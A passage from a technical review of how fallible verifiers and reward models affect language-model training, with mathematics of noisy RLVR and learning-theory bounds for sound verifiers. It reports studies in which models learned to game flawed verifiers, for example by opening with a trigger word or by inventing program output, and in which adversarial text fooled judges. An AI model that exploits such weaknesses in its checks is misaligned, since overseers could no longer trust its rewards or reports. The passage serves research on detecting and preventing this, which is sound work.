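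The flawed answers were written without access to the reward models, so this is an average-case test on deliberately misleading text. It measures how often a reward model scores the good answer higher, and guessing would achieve 50%. The eight reward models averaged between 67.5% and 84.1%, but each scored below 70% on at least one subcategory. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer in only 21% of the pairs that tested missing caveats.

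Larger models did not always score higher. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, below one with 3 billion (82.8%) and one with 8 billion (84.1%). It did score higher than the 1.8-billion-parameter model in its own family, which averaged 70.0%. Larger models may well be harder to mislead when everything else is equal, but differences in training can outweigh the effect of size.

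Liu and colleagues also propose a defence that needs no retraining. Each of these reward models turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h. The defence changes only the list of weights, w, which is called the *reward head*.

1. Choose the three or four subcategories of professional questions on which the model does worst.
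2. In each one, find the example pairs in which the model prefers the flawed answer. Subtract the good answer's h from the flawed answer's h and average the differences. The result is a direction along which the model gives undeserved credit.
3. Let P be the projection onto the space that these directions span, and replace w with w − αPw, where α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose a flawed answer leads by 4 points and differs from the good one only along these directions. The edit multiplies its lead by 1 − α. At α = 1 the edited model ignores the misleading features, so the two answers tie. At α = 1.25 the flawed answer trails by 1 point. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model, with values between 1.1 and 2.5. Because these values are all above 1, the edited models lower the score of any answer that has the misleading features, including an honest one.

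On the targeted subcategories, the models preferred the good answer in 86% of pairs on average, up from 62%. Fine-tuning them on the same examples, mixed with general data, brought the average to about 70%. The paper states an average gain of 21.1 points, but the gains it reports for the eight models average 24. On the other subcategories, five models improved and three got worse by less than 2 points, although the text reports an improvement for all eight.

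The edit removed nearly two-thirds of the errors on the flaws it targeted, but the models still preferred the flawed answer in about one pair in seven. The test pairs were new, but they contained the same kinds of flaw as the examples. Liu and colleagues didn't use the edited models in training or to select among many answers, and they don't report searching for new errors in them. The edit changes the score along only three or four directions out of a thousand or more, so a prover with query access could look for undeserved credit along the others. The method also works only on models whose internal numbers the developer can read, which excludes language-model judges that answer in words.

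### What a failed attack leaves open

A single accepted argument for a false claim refutes worst-case soundness. The 100-token sequence did this for Skywork-1.5B, and improving the model's average accuracy would not restore soundness as long as the sequence still worked. A failed attack does not prove soundness, because it bounds only the success rate of that attack with that budget. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible sequences of 100 tokens, and any search tries only a tiny share of them.

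A search can miss errors that are known to exist. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, one judge accepted each of two meaningless strings as the answer to more than 60% of the problems. The researchers trained an ordinary model against this judge for 300 steps. Only 5 of its 76,800 responses fell into any of the known types of empty answer, and it never learned to exploit the judge's errors. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to write such strings more often, and it exploited the same judge in all three runs on hard problems. A developer who saw only the first run would have had no reason to distrust the judge.

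A developer needs a proof to rule out every attack of a given kind. *CluCERT* (2025) describes certificates for text classifiers, each proving that no replacement of up to d words in a particular text changes the verdict. This covers even word replacements nobody has thought of, but it doesn't cover 100 added tokens or an entirely new response, because the limit applies only to replaced words.

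## Training a model on a fallible verifier's verdicts

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts can have the same effect as a deliberate attack, because training strengthens whatever the verifier accepts. But many models have improved under imperfect verifiers, so some errors must be much less harmful than others.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training updates the model's weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. A common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the average reward for that problem from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

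### When error rates are constant

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each problem as a *bandit*, a gambling machine with several arms, where each arm is one way of answering. In the simplest case there are two arms, correct and wrong. Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly. As before, the verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Let J = t − f, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. The average reward is

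m = pt + (1 − p)f = f + pJ.

A correct answer therefore receives (1 − p)J more reward than the average, and a wrong one receives pJ less, a difference of J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ = √(m(1 − m)), so the difference becomes J/σ.

To find the effect on p, write p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a number that training adjusts. Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of a correct answer at rate 1 − p and lowers that of a wrong answer at rate p. Averaged over both kinds of answer, the update moves z at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)J/σ. Since p itself changes by p(1 − p) per unit of z,

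dp/dτ = η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²,

where τ is training time and η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as p is strictly between 0 and 1, so J alone sets the direction:

- If J > 0, accuracy rises towards 100%, and verifier errors only slow it down.
- If J = 0, accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If J < 0, accuracy falls towards zero, however good the model was at the start.

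Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model that initially solved 12.8% of them. They randomly reversed correct verdicts at fixed rates and trained the model for 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
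| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction near J = 0, as predicted. The two verifiers with J = 0.3 differ because σ depends on a verifier's overall acceptance rate. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for the strict one and 0.7 for the lenient one.

The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. They might not if the developer penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as many do. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty, accuracy settles at an intermediate level that depends on J.

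Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was 0.4.

### Error rates that change during training

The rate f is an average over the wrong answers the model currently writes, so it can change as training changes those answers. In an invented example, the verifier accepts correct answers 90% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 5% of the time, and one rare type of wrong answer every time. At the start, 20% of the model's answers are correct, 0.01% are of the rare type, and the rest are ordinary wrong answers.

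Suppose each type's share grows or shrinks at a relative rate equal to its average reward minus the overall average. A type with starting share x and acceptance rate r then has a share proportional to x·e^(rτ) at time τ.

| Time | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare wrong | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.01% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 0.08% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.08% | 0.14% | 0.90 | 0.26 |
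| 40 | 97% | almost 0 | 3% | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 76 | 50% | almost 0 | 50% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 8% | almost 0 | 92% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

The rare type overtakes the correct one when 0.0001·e^τ = 0.2·e^(0.9τ), which gives τ = 10 · ln 2000 ≈ 76. Accuracy peaks at 99.8% at τ ≈ 12, exactly when J reaches zero. By then the model writes almost no ordinary wrong answers, so most of its remaining errors are the type the verifier always accepts.

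The theory still holds here, since the sign of J gives the right direction at every moment, and Rad and colleagues say their equation describes only the current direction. But measuring J once, before training, and relying on it for the whole run would be a mistake. Watching the reward wouldn't help either, because it never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already described such *overoptimisation* for learned reward models in their 2022 scaling laws, which *Checking the Checkers* cites.

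The example depends on the verifier rejecting one correct answer in ten. If it rejected only one in a hundred, the rare type would need about 760 time units to catch up. If it accepted every correct answer, the rare type would never catch up, because two equally rewarded types keep the same ratio under this growth rule, as *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) points out. False rejections do little harm when a developer draws many answers from a fixed model, but in this example they determine which type ends up more common.

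The growth rule also assumes conditions that favor rare answers. Rad and colleagues derive it for updates that include a penalty on how far each step moves the model. Without the penalty, an answer's growth also depends on how common it already is, so a rare type would grow far more slowly. In practice the model might never write one, since only about one in 40 batches of 256 answers would contain an answer of this type.

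### Which errors a model learns to use

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption of constant errors by building specific flaws into a correct checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with the correct checker raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

False rejections mostly delayed learning, even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. One model avoided these rejections by answering in Chinese.

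False acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model learned to begin its responses with that word, and once the verifier accepted everything, its verdicts no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had started writing Python code, which it couldn't run, and making up the output.

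In another comparison, one verifier accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the true value, and a second accepted them on only one side. The second makes strictly fewer errors, so its J is at least as high for any model, yet training with it gave worse results. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the models learned from it to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

They then tried many short phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on how common a phrase was at the start and whether responses containing it tended to be correct. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong responses caused collapse, but rare ones usually faded. The rare type in the invented example might well have faded too.

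One possible reason is that a model uses the same weights for every problem, so learning to avoid a wrong answer on one problem affects the others. Li and colleagues studied this by training a network on 64 single-digit multiplications. The network had about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number, so its error rate was always the same. The researchers varied only how many problems shared a wrong number.

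Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own rewarded wrong number, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because that number was penalised on all the other problems. When all 64 problems had the same rewarded wrong number, the share rose to 16.0% on average, with large differences between runs. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong number came to make up most of the rewarded answers. The effect of sharing disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network.

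This affects which errors a developer should fix first. In another test, the verifier accepted both a shared wrong number and an individual one on every problem. Removing either kind eliminated the same number of errors, but accuracy after training was 98.7% when the researchers removed the shared error and 90.9% when they removed the individual ones. The gap was 38 percentage points at the higher learning rate. Nobody has yet repeated this test on a large language model, where a shared error is more likely to be a habit of reasoning than an identical number.

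### What the training record can't show

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect wrongly accepted answers by keeping better records. Their result covers a record that contains every prompt, response, verdict, weight and gradient, but no other information about correctness. If the verdicts are the same in a world where every accepted answer is correct and a world where some are wrong, training proceeds identically in both and produces the same record. No method that uses only this record can tell the two worlds apart, or guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

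The theorem assumes that the verdicts are the only information about correctness. Developers usually know a little more, for example that an empty response is not a proof, but that knowledge has to come from outside the verifier.

Moya and colleagues propose audits, in which a trusted source labels some of the answers the verifier accepts. Their correction lowers the probability of the audited errors and is designed to leave the growth in total acceptance unchanged, so that correct answers replace wrong ones. They tested it on a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. Ordinary GRPO led the model to copy the hint, and the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, although only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%.

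This was an easy case for audits, because copying the hint was a single, frequent error that a small sample was bound to reveal. Egashira and colleagues had less success when they occasionally replaced the flawed verifier with a correct one. Using the correct verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

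### Correcting the gradient

If a developer knows the rates t and f at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers, they can remove the effect of its errors on the average reward by replacing each reward r with (r − f)/J, where J = t − f. A correct answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0, just as with a perfect verifier. Dividing by J also increases the standard deviation of the rewards, tenfold when J is 0.1. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change, so the published methods apply their corrections after normalising.

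*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the verifier's error rates and uses them to correct the update. It recovered the lost performance when errors were simulated at fixed rates. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with real reward models, using error rates estimated from labelled examples. Another method uses only the false-rejection rate, which it estimates by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier.

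Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show where such corrections fail. They trained a model on answer keys containing mistakes the same model had made before training. Training on wrong keys alone gave accuracy 9 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones. Earlier work had found such keys almost harmless, but about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in its data were correct, and Zhu and Kang removed these before training. When half the keys were wrong, the correction that uses the false-rejection rate did no better than plain GRPO.

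The bandit analysis suggests why. On a problem with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the key. J is therefore negative on that problem if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, even if J is positive on average. A correction based only on the verdict still rewards accepted answers more than rejected ones, so it can't reverse the direction of learning.

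By October 2026, nobody had tested either correction against errors that a model learns to trigger. In the invented example, a developer who measured f at the start would still correct for a rate of 5% after the true rate had risen to nearly 100%.

### More accurate and hardened verifiers

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts how well it will train a model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges with at most 81% accuracy made a model worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. But one verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, and using it for training added only 0.8 points. In another comparison, a judge that worked through a checklist trained better models than specialised reward models did, despite scoring lower on a benchmark.

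A verifier's accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor guide to how well it works in training, partly because the benchmark contains answers from other models or from an earlier version of the one being trained. One verifier's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, whether or not a model can learn to reproduce it. In one study, programming tests that missed some bugs raised the training reward by 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new tasks, and the wrong programs they let through did not become more common over 800 training steps.

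The evidence for all this is rather narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

A developer can also *harden* a judge by finding text that fools it and training it to reject that text. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false acceptances during a training run from 655 to 42 over ten random seeds. A few runs that went badly wrong account for much of that average, and the median fell less, from 168 to 40. Hardening also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets.

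The researchers then searched for new text to use against the hardened judges, and the text they found still produced false-acceptance rates of 8.75% to 31%. The hardened judges were much safer against a model trained in the ordinary way, but not against a prover that searches directly for their errors. The experiment used only one pairing of model and judge, so the improvement might be smaller with other pairings.

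### Verifiers that check verifiers

Another approach is to have a second model review the first verifier's criticisms. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model to write mathematical proofs, with a learned verifier supplying the reward.

The verifier reads a proof, lists any flaws, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its developers first trained it to match scores from mathematical experts. But this rewarded only the score, so the verifier could receive the full reward for giving a bad proof a low score while listing flaws that didn't exist. They therefore used expert ratings of the verifier's reports to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became its scoring accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.

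The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before. The ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so part of the gain may come from exploiting the meta-verifier's errors.

The second check reduces invented criticisms, which can lead to false rejections. It can't catch a flaw that the verifier overlooks, because a report that lists no flaws gives the meta-verifier nothing to check. To catch these flaws, Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times on each proof. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no report contains a confirmed flaw, the proof is labeled correct. They send unclear cases to experts or drop them from the dataset.

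Reading each proof many times is practical only if a second check filters out the flaws that the verifier invents. Suppose one reading of a flawed proof finds the flaw 10% of the time. Then 64 independent readings will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if each reading also invents a flaw in 5% of valid proofs, only about 4% of valid proofs will get through all 64 readings without the second check.

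If the verifier consistently misses a certain kind of error, the procedure labels proofs containing that error as correct, and the next version of the verifier learns from those labels. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no false-acceptance rate.

Experts gave the finished system's proofs 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, and the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each complete solution passed all 64 checks. Across these two contests and a Chinese olympiad, the system fell short on four of 24 problems, far too few failures to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass.

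## Learning a sound verifier from a fixed set of examples

Learning theory can bound a verifier's errors before it is trained, given enough training examples and some assumptions, whereas tests and attacks can reveal errors only afterward. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan et al.) derives such bounds for verifiers of step-by-step reasoning. Its guarantees are *probably approximately correct*, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, the learned verifier fails on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

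A verifier in this framework reads a problem and the steps written so far, and decides whether the latest step follows from what came before. To check a whole trace, it runs on the first step alone, then on the first two steps, and so on. It accepts the trace if it approves every step, and otherwise reports the first step it rejected. The learner chooses a verifier from a class H, such as the verifiers given by all possible settings of a network's weights. Most of the results assume *realizability*, meaning that H contains a verifier h* that is always right.

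### Small error on familiar traces

In *simple verification*, the learner receives m traces from a fixed distribution. An expert has marked the first faulty step in each trace or confirmed that there is none. The learned verifier should agree with the expert on all but a fraction ε of new traces from that distribution.

The learner can output any verifier in H that makes no mistakes on the training traces. At least one exists, because h* makes none. But a bad verifier, one that fails on more than a share ε of traces, might also get through by luck. For any particular bad verifier, the chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad verifiers, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This equals δ when

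m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

If |H| = 2^20 (about a million verifiers), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are about 13.9 and 3.0, so about 1,700 traces are enough. If H contained only one verifier, the formula would give 300, in line with the 3/n rule for error-free tests. The other 1,400 traces account for choosing among a million verifiers.

A million verifiers would be a tiny class of neural networks. A network with one million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, for which the formula gives about 2.2 billion traces. The bound has to hold for the worst possible class and distribution, so networks often learn from far fewer. For infinite classes, Balcan and colleagues replace ln|H| with a term of order d·log T. T is the maximum length of a trace, and d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the verifiers in H can produce every pattern of verdicts.

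Simple verification gives only average-case soundness, so the guarantee no longer holds once a prover starts rewriting rejected steps. It also doesn't require the steps to reach a solution, so the empty promise that the Qwen verifier wrongly accepted could count as a correct trace.

### Rejecting every faulty trace on most problems

*Trustable verification* needs better data, so Balcan and colleagues assume that a reference reasoner supplies all the correct proofs of each training problem, and that no problem has more than k of them. For example, k = 1 for a solver for logical formulas that always branches in the same way. The learned verifier must accept every reference proof and reject everything else, whoever writes it, on all but a share ε of new problems.

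The reference reasoner supplies no faulty traces, so the learner makes its own:

1. It arranges the reference proofs of a problem as a tree, in which proofs that begin with the same steps share a trunk.
2. At each point in the tree, it lists every possible next step that does not continue a reference proof.
3. It labels each of these steps as faulty, given the steps before it.

Suppose a problem has one reference proof of five steps, and each step is chosen from 1,000 possible steps. The learner creates 5 × 999 = 4,995 faulty examples. There are 10^15 possible five-step traces, but the first departure from the reference proof in any wrong trace is among these examples. A verifier that rejects all 4,995 faulty examples and approves the five correct steps therefore judges all 10^15 traces correctly.

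The earlier proof still works if we replace traces with whole problems. A verifier fails on a problem if it makes any mistake on it, and a verifier that fails on more than a share ε of problems makes no mistakes on m sampled problems with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. About 1,700 problems are therefore enough for a much stronger guarantee. The guarantee is stronger because each problem now comes with a complete list of proofs and thousands of labels instead of one marked trace.

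### Accepting only what every consistent verifier accepts

Most problems have too many correct proofs to list, so in *single-proof verification* the reasoner supplies only one correct proof of each training problem, chosen at random. On all but a fraction ε of new problems, the learned verifier must still reject every faulty trace, but it may reject up to a fraction η of the correct proofs, weighted by how often the reasoner would produce them.

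The learner can no longer make negative examples, because a step that departs from the one known proof may belong to another correct proof. Since all the training proofs are correct, even a verifier that accepts everything makes no mistakes on them. Balcan and colleagues therefore have the learner keep every verifier in H that accepts all the training proofs. The learner accepts a new trace only if every verifier it kept accepts that trace.

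This *intersection rule* never accepts a faulty trace. The perfect verifier h* accepts every correct proof, so the examples never rule it out, and it rejects every faulty trace. This holds for any distribution and any number of examples, including none, so the rule is sound on every problem. More examples only allow it to accept more correct proofs.

The idea goes back to *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988), whose learner answers "I don't know" when the formulas that fit its data disagree. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proved that no method guaranteed to avoid errors can answer more often than such a rule does. If a method accepts a trace that some verifier consistent with the data rejects, that verifier might be h*, and accepting the trace would then be an error.

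To see how many examples the rule needs, consider a set of verifiers that would together reject a share r or more of all correct proofs. All of them remain after m examples only if none of those proofs appears in the sample, which has probability at most (1 − r)^m. The learner could end up with any subset of H, and there are 2^|H| subsets, so the chance that it ends up rejecting a share r or more is at most 2^|H|·e^(−rm). A verifier that rejects more than a share η of the correct proofs on more than a share ε of problems rejects more than ηε of all correct proofs. Setting r = ηε and the chance of failure to δ gives

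m = (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε).

The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. This logarithm is ln|H| when the outcome is a single verifier from H, but |H| ln 2 when it is a subset of H. The table uses the same values as before, with η = 0.1.

| Possible outcomes of learning | How many | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier from H (simple or trustable verification) | 2^20 | about 1,700 |
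| An intersection of verifiers from any class | up to 2^1,048,576 | about 727 million |
| An intersection that always belongs to H itself | 2^20 | about 17,000 |

The last row applies to *intersection-closed* classes. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms, and each verifier accepts the proofs that use only axioms from some subset of them, which gives 2^20 verifiers. The intersection rule accepts a proof if each of its axioms has appeared in some training proof, so it only has to learn which of the 20 axioms are allowed.

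For other classes, the huge number can be close to what the rule needs. Suppose the possible proofs of one problem are divided into |H| equal groups, and each verifier rejects a different group. One group contains the faulty traces, and the rest are correct. A training proof eliminates only the verifier that rejects its group, so the rule accepts a group only after seeing a proof from it. With |H| = 2^20, the rule needs about 2.4 million proofs of this problem to accept 90% of the correct ones. If the problem makes up just over 1% of the problems drawn, that means about 240 million examples.

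Other methods can't avoid the dependence on |H| either. Balcan and colleagues show that after |H|/4 examples from such a class (about 260,000 here), any learned verifier that accepts at least half of the correct proofs also accepts a faulty one with probability at least 1/3.

For an infinite class, the rule may never accept anything useful, even if the VC dimension is small. In a geometric example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, each verifier accepts the points on one side of a straight line, and the correct cases lie along a curved arc. The rule accepts only points inside the smallest convex region that contains the examples. A new point on the arc almost never falls inside that region, so the rule rejects practically every new correct case, however many examples it is given.

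### Recognising proofs and writing them

If each problem has one reference proof, a trustable verifier that rejects a trace at its first departure from that proof can also be used to write the proof. The user tries possible first steps until the verifier approves one, then does the same for each later step. In the example with five steps and 1,000 options, this takes at most 5,000 calls. Conversely, anyone who can write the reference proof can check a trace by comparing the two. Learning to verify is about as hard as learning to write in this case because the verifier must reject even valid steps that do not lead to the reference proof.

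The equivalence fails when there are too many possible steps to try, or when the verifier only has to reject complete faulty proofs. Balcan and colleagues give the example of logical formulas that have exactly one satisfying assignment, meaning one way to set the variables to true or false that makes the formula true. Each step of a proof sets one variable. A program can quickly check a complete assignment, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find the satisfying assignment for every such formula.

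When the training data contain only one correct answer per question, learning to write answers can be much easier than learning to recognise them. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, assume that the true standard of correctness belongs to a finite class R of possible verifiers. Their learner starts by giving each of these verifiers a weight of 1, and then repeats the following steps:

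1. It reads a question and gives the answer with the most total weight behind it, counting the verifiers that would accept it.
2. It sees a correct answer to the question, which may differ from its own. Nobody tells it whether its own answer was right.
3. It removes the verifiers that reject the correct answer it was shown. Among the others, it doubles the weight of those that reject its own answer.

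The total weight never grows. The added weight belongs to verifiers that accept the shown answer but not the learner's, and the learner chose its answer because at least as much weight supported it. The verifiers that accept only the learner's answer therefore lose at least as much weight as the others gain. Each wrong answer doubles the true verifier's weight. After M wrong answers, that weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the initial total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million verifiers, the learner gives at most 20 wrong answers, however many questions it receives.

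In the example with |H| groups of proofs, a learner that only has to write a proof can copy the first one it sees, but one that has to recognise nearly all correct proofs would need millions of examples.

A learner that only needs to write correct answers can still fail if it picks a verifier that fits the data and gives any answer that verifier accepts. Joshi and colleagues give an example with two verifiers, one that accepts only the answer 0 and one that accepts both 0 and 1. If 0 is the only correct answer, both verifiers fit every example, but a learner that picks the second may answer 1 to every new question.

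For infinite classes, a complete list of correct answers can be far more useful than single examples. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a class with three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. Either 1 is correct on every question, along with 2 or 3 depending on the question, or 2 and 3 are correct on every question and 1 never is. The learner can tell which case it is in from one complete list, or from one verdict on whether 1 is correct. But if the demonstrator never shows 1, no number of examples is enough to learn to answer reliably.

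### When the assumptions fail

A finite set of steps can still be very large. If a step can contain ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^50 possible steps. The number of training problems need not grow much, because the bound for infinite classes increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the learner could never check a verifier against 10^50 departures at every point of a proof. If it checked only a random sample, its guarantee would again cover only typical errors.

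*Complete reference proofs.* Suppose the reference proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² uses induction. A direct proof that pairs up the terms is also valid, but if the reasoner doesn't supply it, the learner labels the direct proof's first step as faulty. The trained verifier may then reject that proof, and using the verifier to reward a model would discourage any unfamiliar method. Even a reworded copy of the reference proof counts as faulty. Joshi and colleagues point out that an olympiad problem has an enormous number of correct solutions, since they can differ in wording, spacing and punctuation. *Verify to Amplify* also assumes a small, complete set, with Balcan and colleagues using stored proofs in place of a human expert during training.

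Single-proof verification does not need a complete list, but it still depends on which proof methods the reasoner tends to use. If the reasoner uses induction in 95% of its proofs, a verifier that rejects every other method meets the target of η = 0.1. A model that mostly uses other methods could have all its correct proofs rejected.

The guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. A trustable verifier with ε = 0.01 may accept faulty traces on 1% of problems. If a new source makes some problems up to ten times as common, this share can rise to 10%. If the prover can choose the problem, it can pick one on which the verifier always fails. The intersection rule stays sound under any such change, although it may reject many more correct proofs.

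*Realizability.* The soundness of the intersection rule depends on h* being in H. If every verifier in H misses the same fallacy, the rule accepts it, and real judges do share errors. A single invalid proof in the training set also eliminates h*, and even experts sometimes approve invalid proofs. If no verifier in H accepts all the training proofs, the rule taken literally accepts everything, because no verifier remains to reject a proof.

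A developer can make realizability more plausible by enlarging H, but the number of examples that the intersection rule needs may grow in proportion to its size. For a class of eight existing judges, about 8,500 proofs would be enough if one of the judges never made a mistake, but no such judge is known for proofs in ordinary language. A class of networks large enough to contain a perfect verifier would need an impossible number of examples, unless it had special structure such as being intersection-closed.

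Balcan and colleagues also study *agnostic* learning, in which H may contain no perfect verifier. For simple and trustable verification, the learner picks the verifier with the fewest failures on the training data. Its failure rate is at most ε above that of the best verifier in H, but the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. With the values used above, their proof requires about 350,000 examples instead of 1,700.

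For trustable verification, this guarantee is much weaker than it may seem. If the best verifier in H handles 70% of problems perfectly, the learned one handles at least 69% perfectly. On each of the other problems, it may accept a faulty trace that a prover could search for, and the user doesn't know which problems these are.

Balcan and colleagues give no agnostic result for single-proof verification. Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Selective Classification* shows that a classifier allowed to abstain can match the performance of the best rule in its class, and that it needs to abstain less often as the data grow. But a learner that matches the verdicts of the best available verifier will accept any fallacy that verifier accepts.

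## Learning a verifier while the prover adapts to it

A guarantee for a verifier learned from fixed examples can fail to hold once the prover starts rewriting the steps the verifier rejects. The developer can collect the new traces, have experts label them and retrain the verifier. But the retrained verifier rejects different steps, so the prover's traces change again.

The trustable verifiers that Balcan and colleagues proposed in 2025 withstand such changes on most problems, but they need a complete list of correct proofs for every training problem. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the verifier as an *online learner*, which receives traces one at a time and corrects itself after each. The traces may come from anywhere, including an adversary who can predict the verifier's next verdict. The verifier's total number of mistakes is guaranteed to stay within a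 limit, however long the sequence is.

### Two kinds of mistake

In each round, the learner reads a problem and a trace of L steps. It outputs ŷ, the position of the first step it considers faulty, or ∞ if it finds no fault. An oracle, such as a human expert, then reveals the correct answer y.

- A **soundness mistake** is ŷ > y: the learner flags the fault too late or not at all.
- A **completeness mistake** is ŷ < y: the learner flags a step before anything has gone wrong.

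Suppose the first fault in a trace is in step 3. If the learner places it in step 4, it makes a soundness mistake, because it has accepted a faulty step even though it rejects the trace. Placing it in step 2 is a completeness mistake, since the learner has rejected a correct step, even though the trace is faulty. These definitions suit a verifier that checks each step as the prover writes it. Balcan and colleagues prove that judging single steps and locating the first fault in a trace have the same mistake limits, provided there is a step that every candidate verifier rejects.

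Finding the first error in a trace can be much harder than judging whether the whole trace is correct. Suppose the only correct trace is a secret sequence of L yes-or-no choices. A learner that judges only whole traces can reject everything until the secret sequence appears, making one mistake. If it must also identify the first wrong choice, an adversary can force it to make at least L/2 mistakes.

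### What one soundness mistake can buy

Under the realizability assumption, the class H contains a verifier that always agrees with the oracle. If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can keep every verifier that has agreed with the oracle so far and accept a step if most of them accept it. When this vote is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining verifiers. It never discards the perfect one, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which means at most 19 for a million verifiers.

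A learner that may never make a soundness mistake has to follow the intersection rule and reject a step if any remaining verifier rejects it. Each wrongful rejection eliminates at least one verifier, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes. For some classes, an adversary can force all of them. Suppose there are a million traces, exactly one of which is faulty, and a million verifiers that each reject a different trace. The adversary presents the correct traces one by one. Each time, one remaining verifier rejects the trace, so the learner has to reject it too, and the oracle's answer eliminates only that verifier. The learner rejects 999,999 correct traces before it can identify the faulty one.

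If the learner is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until the oracle reports a fault. That report identifies the perfect verifier, so the learner makes one mistake in total.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does. Balcan and colleagues also study learners with a separate penalty for each kind of mistake. In this class, insisting on perfect soundness is the better policy only if one wrong acceptance does more harm than 999,999 wrongful rejections.

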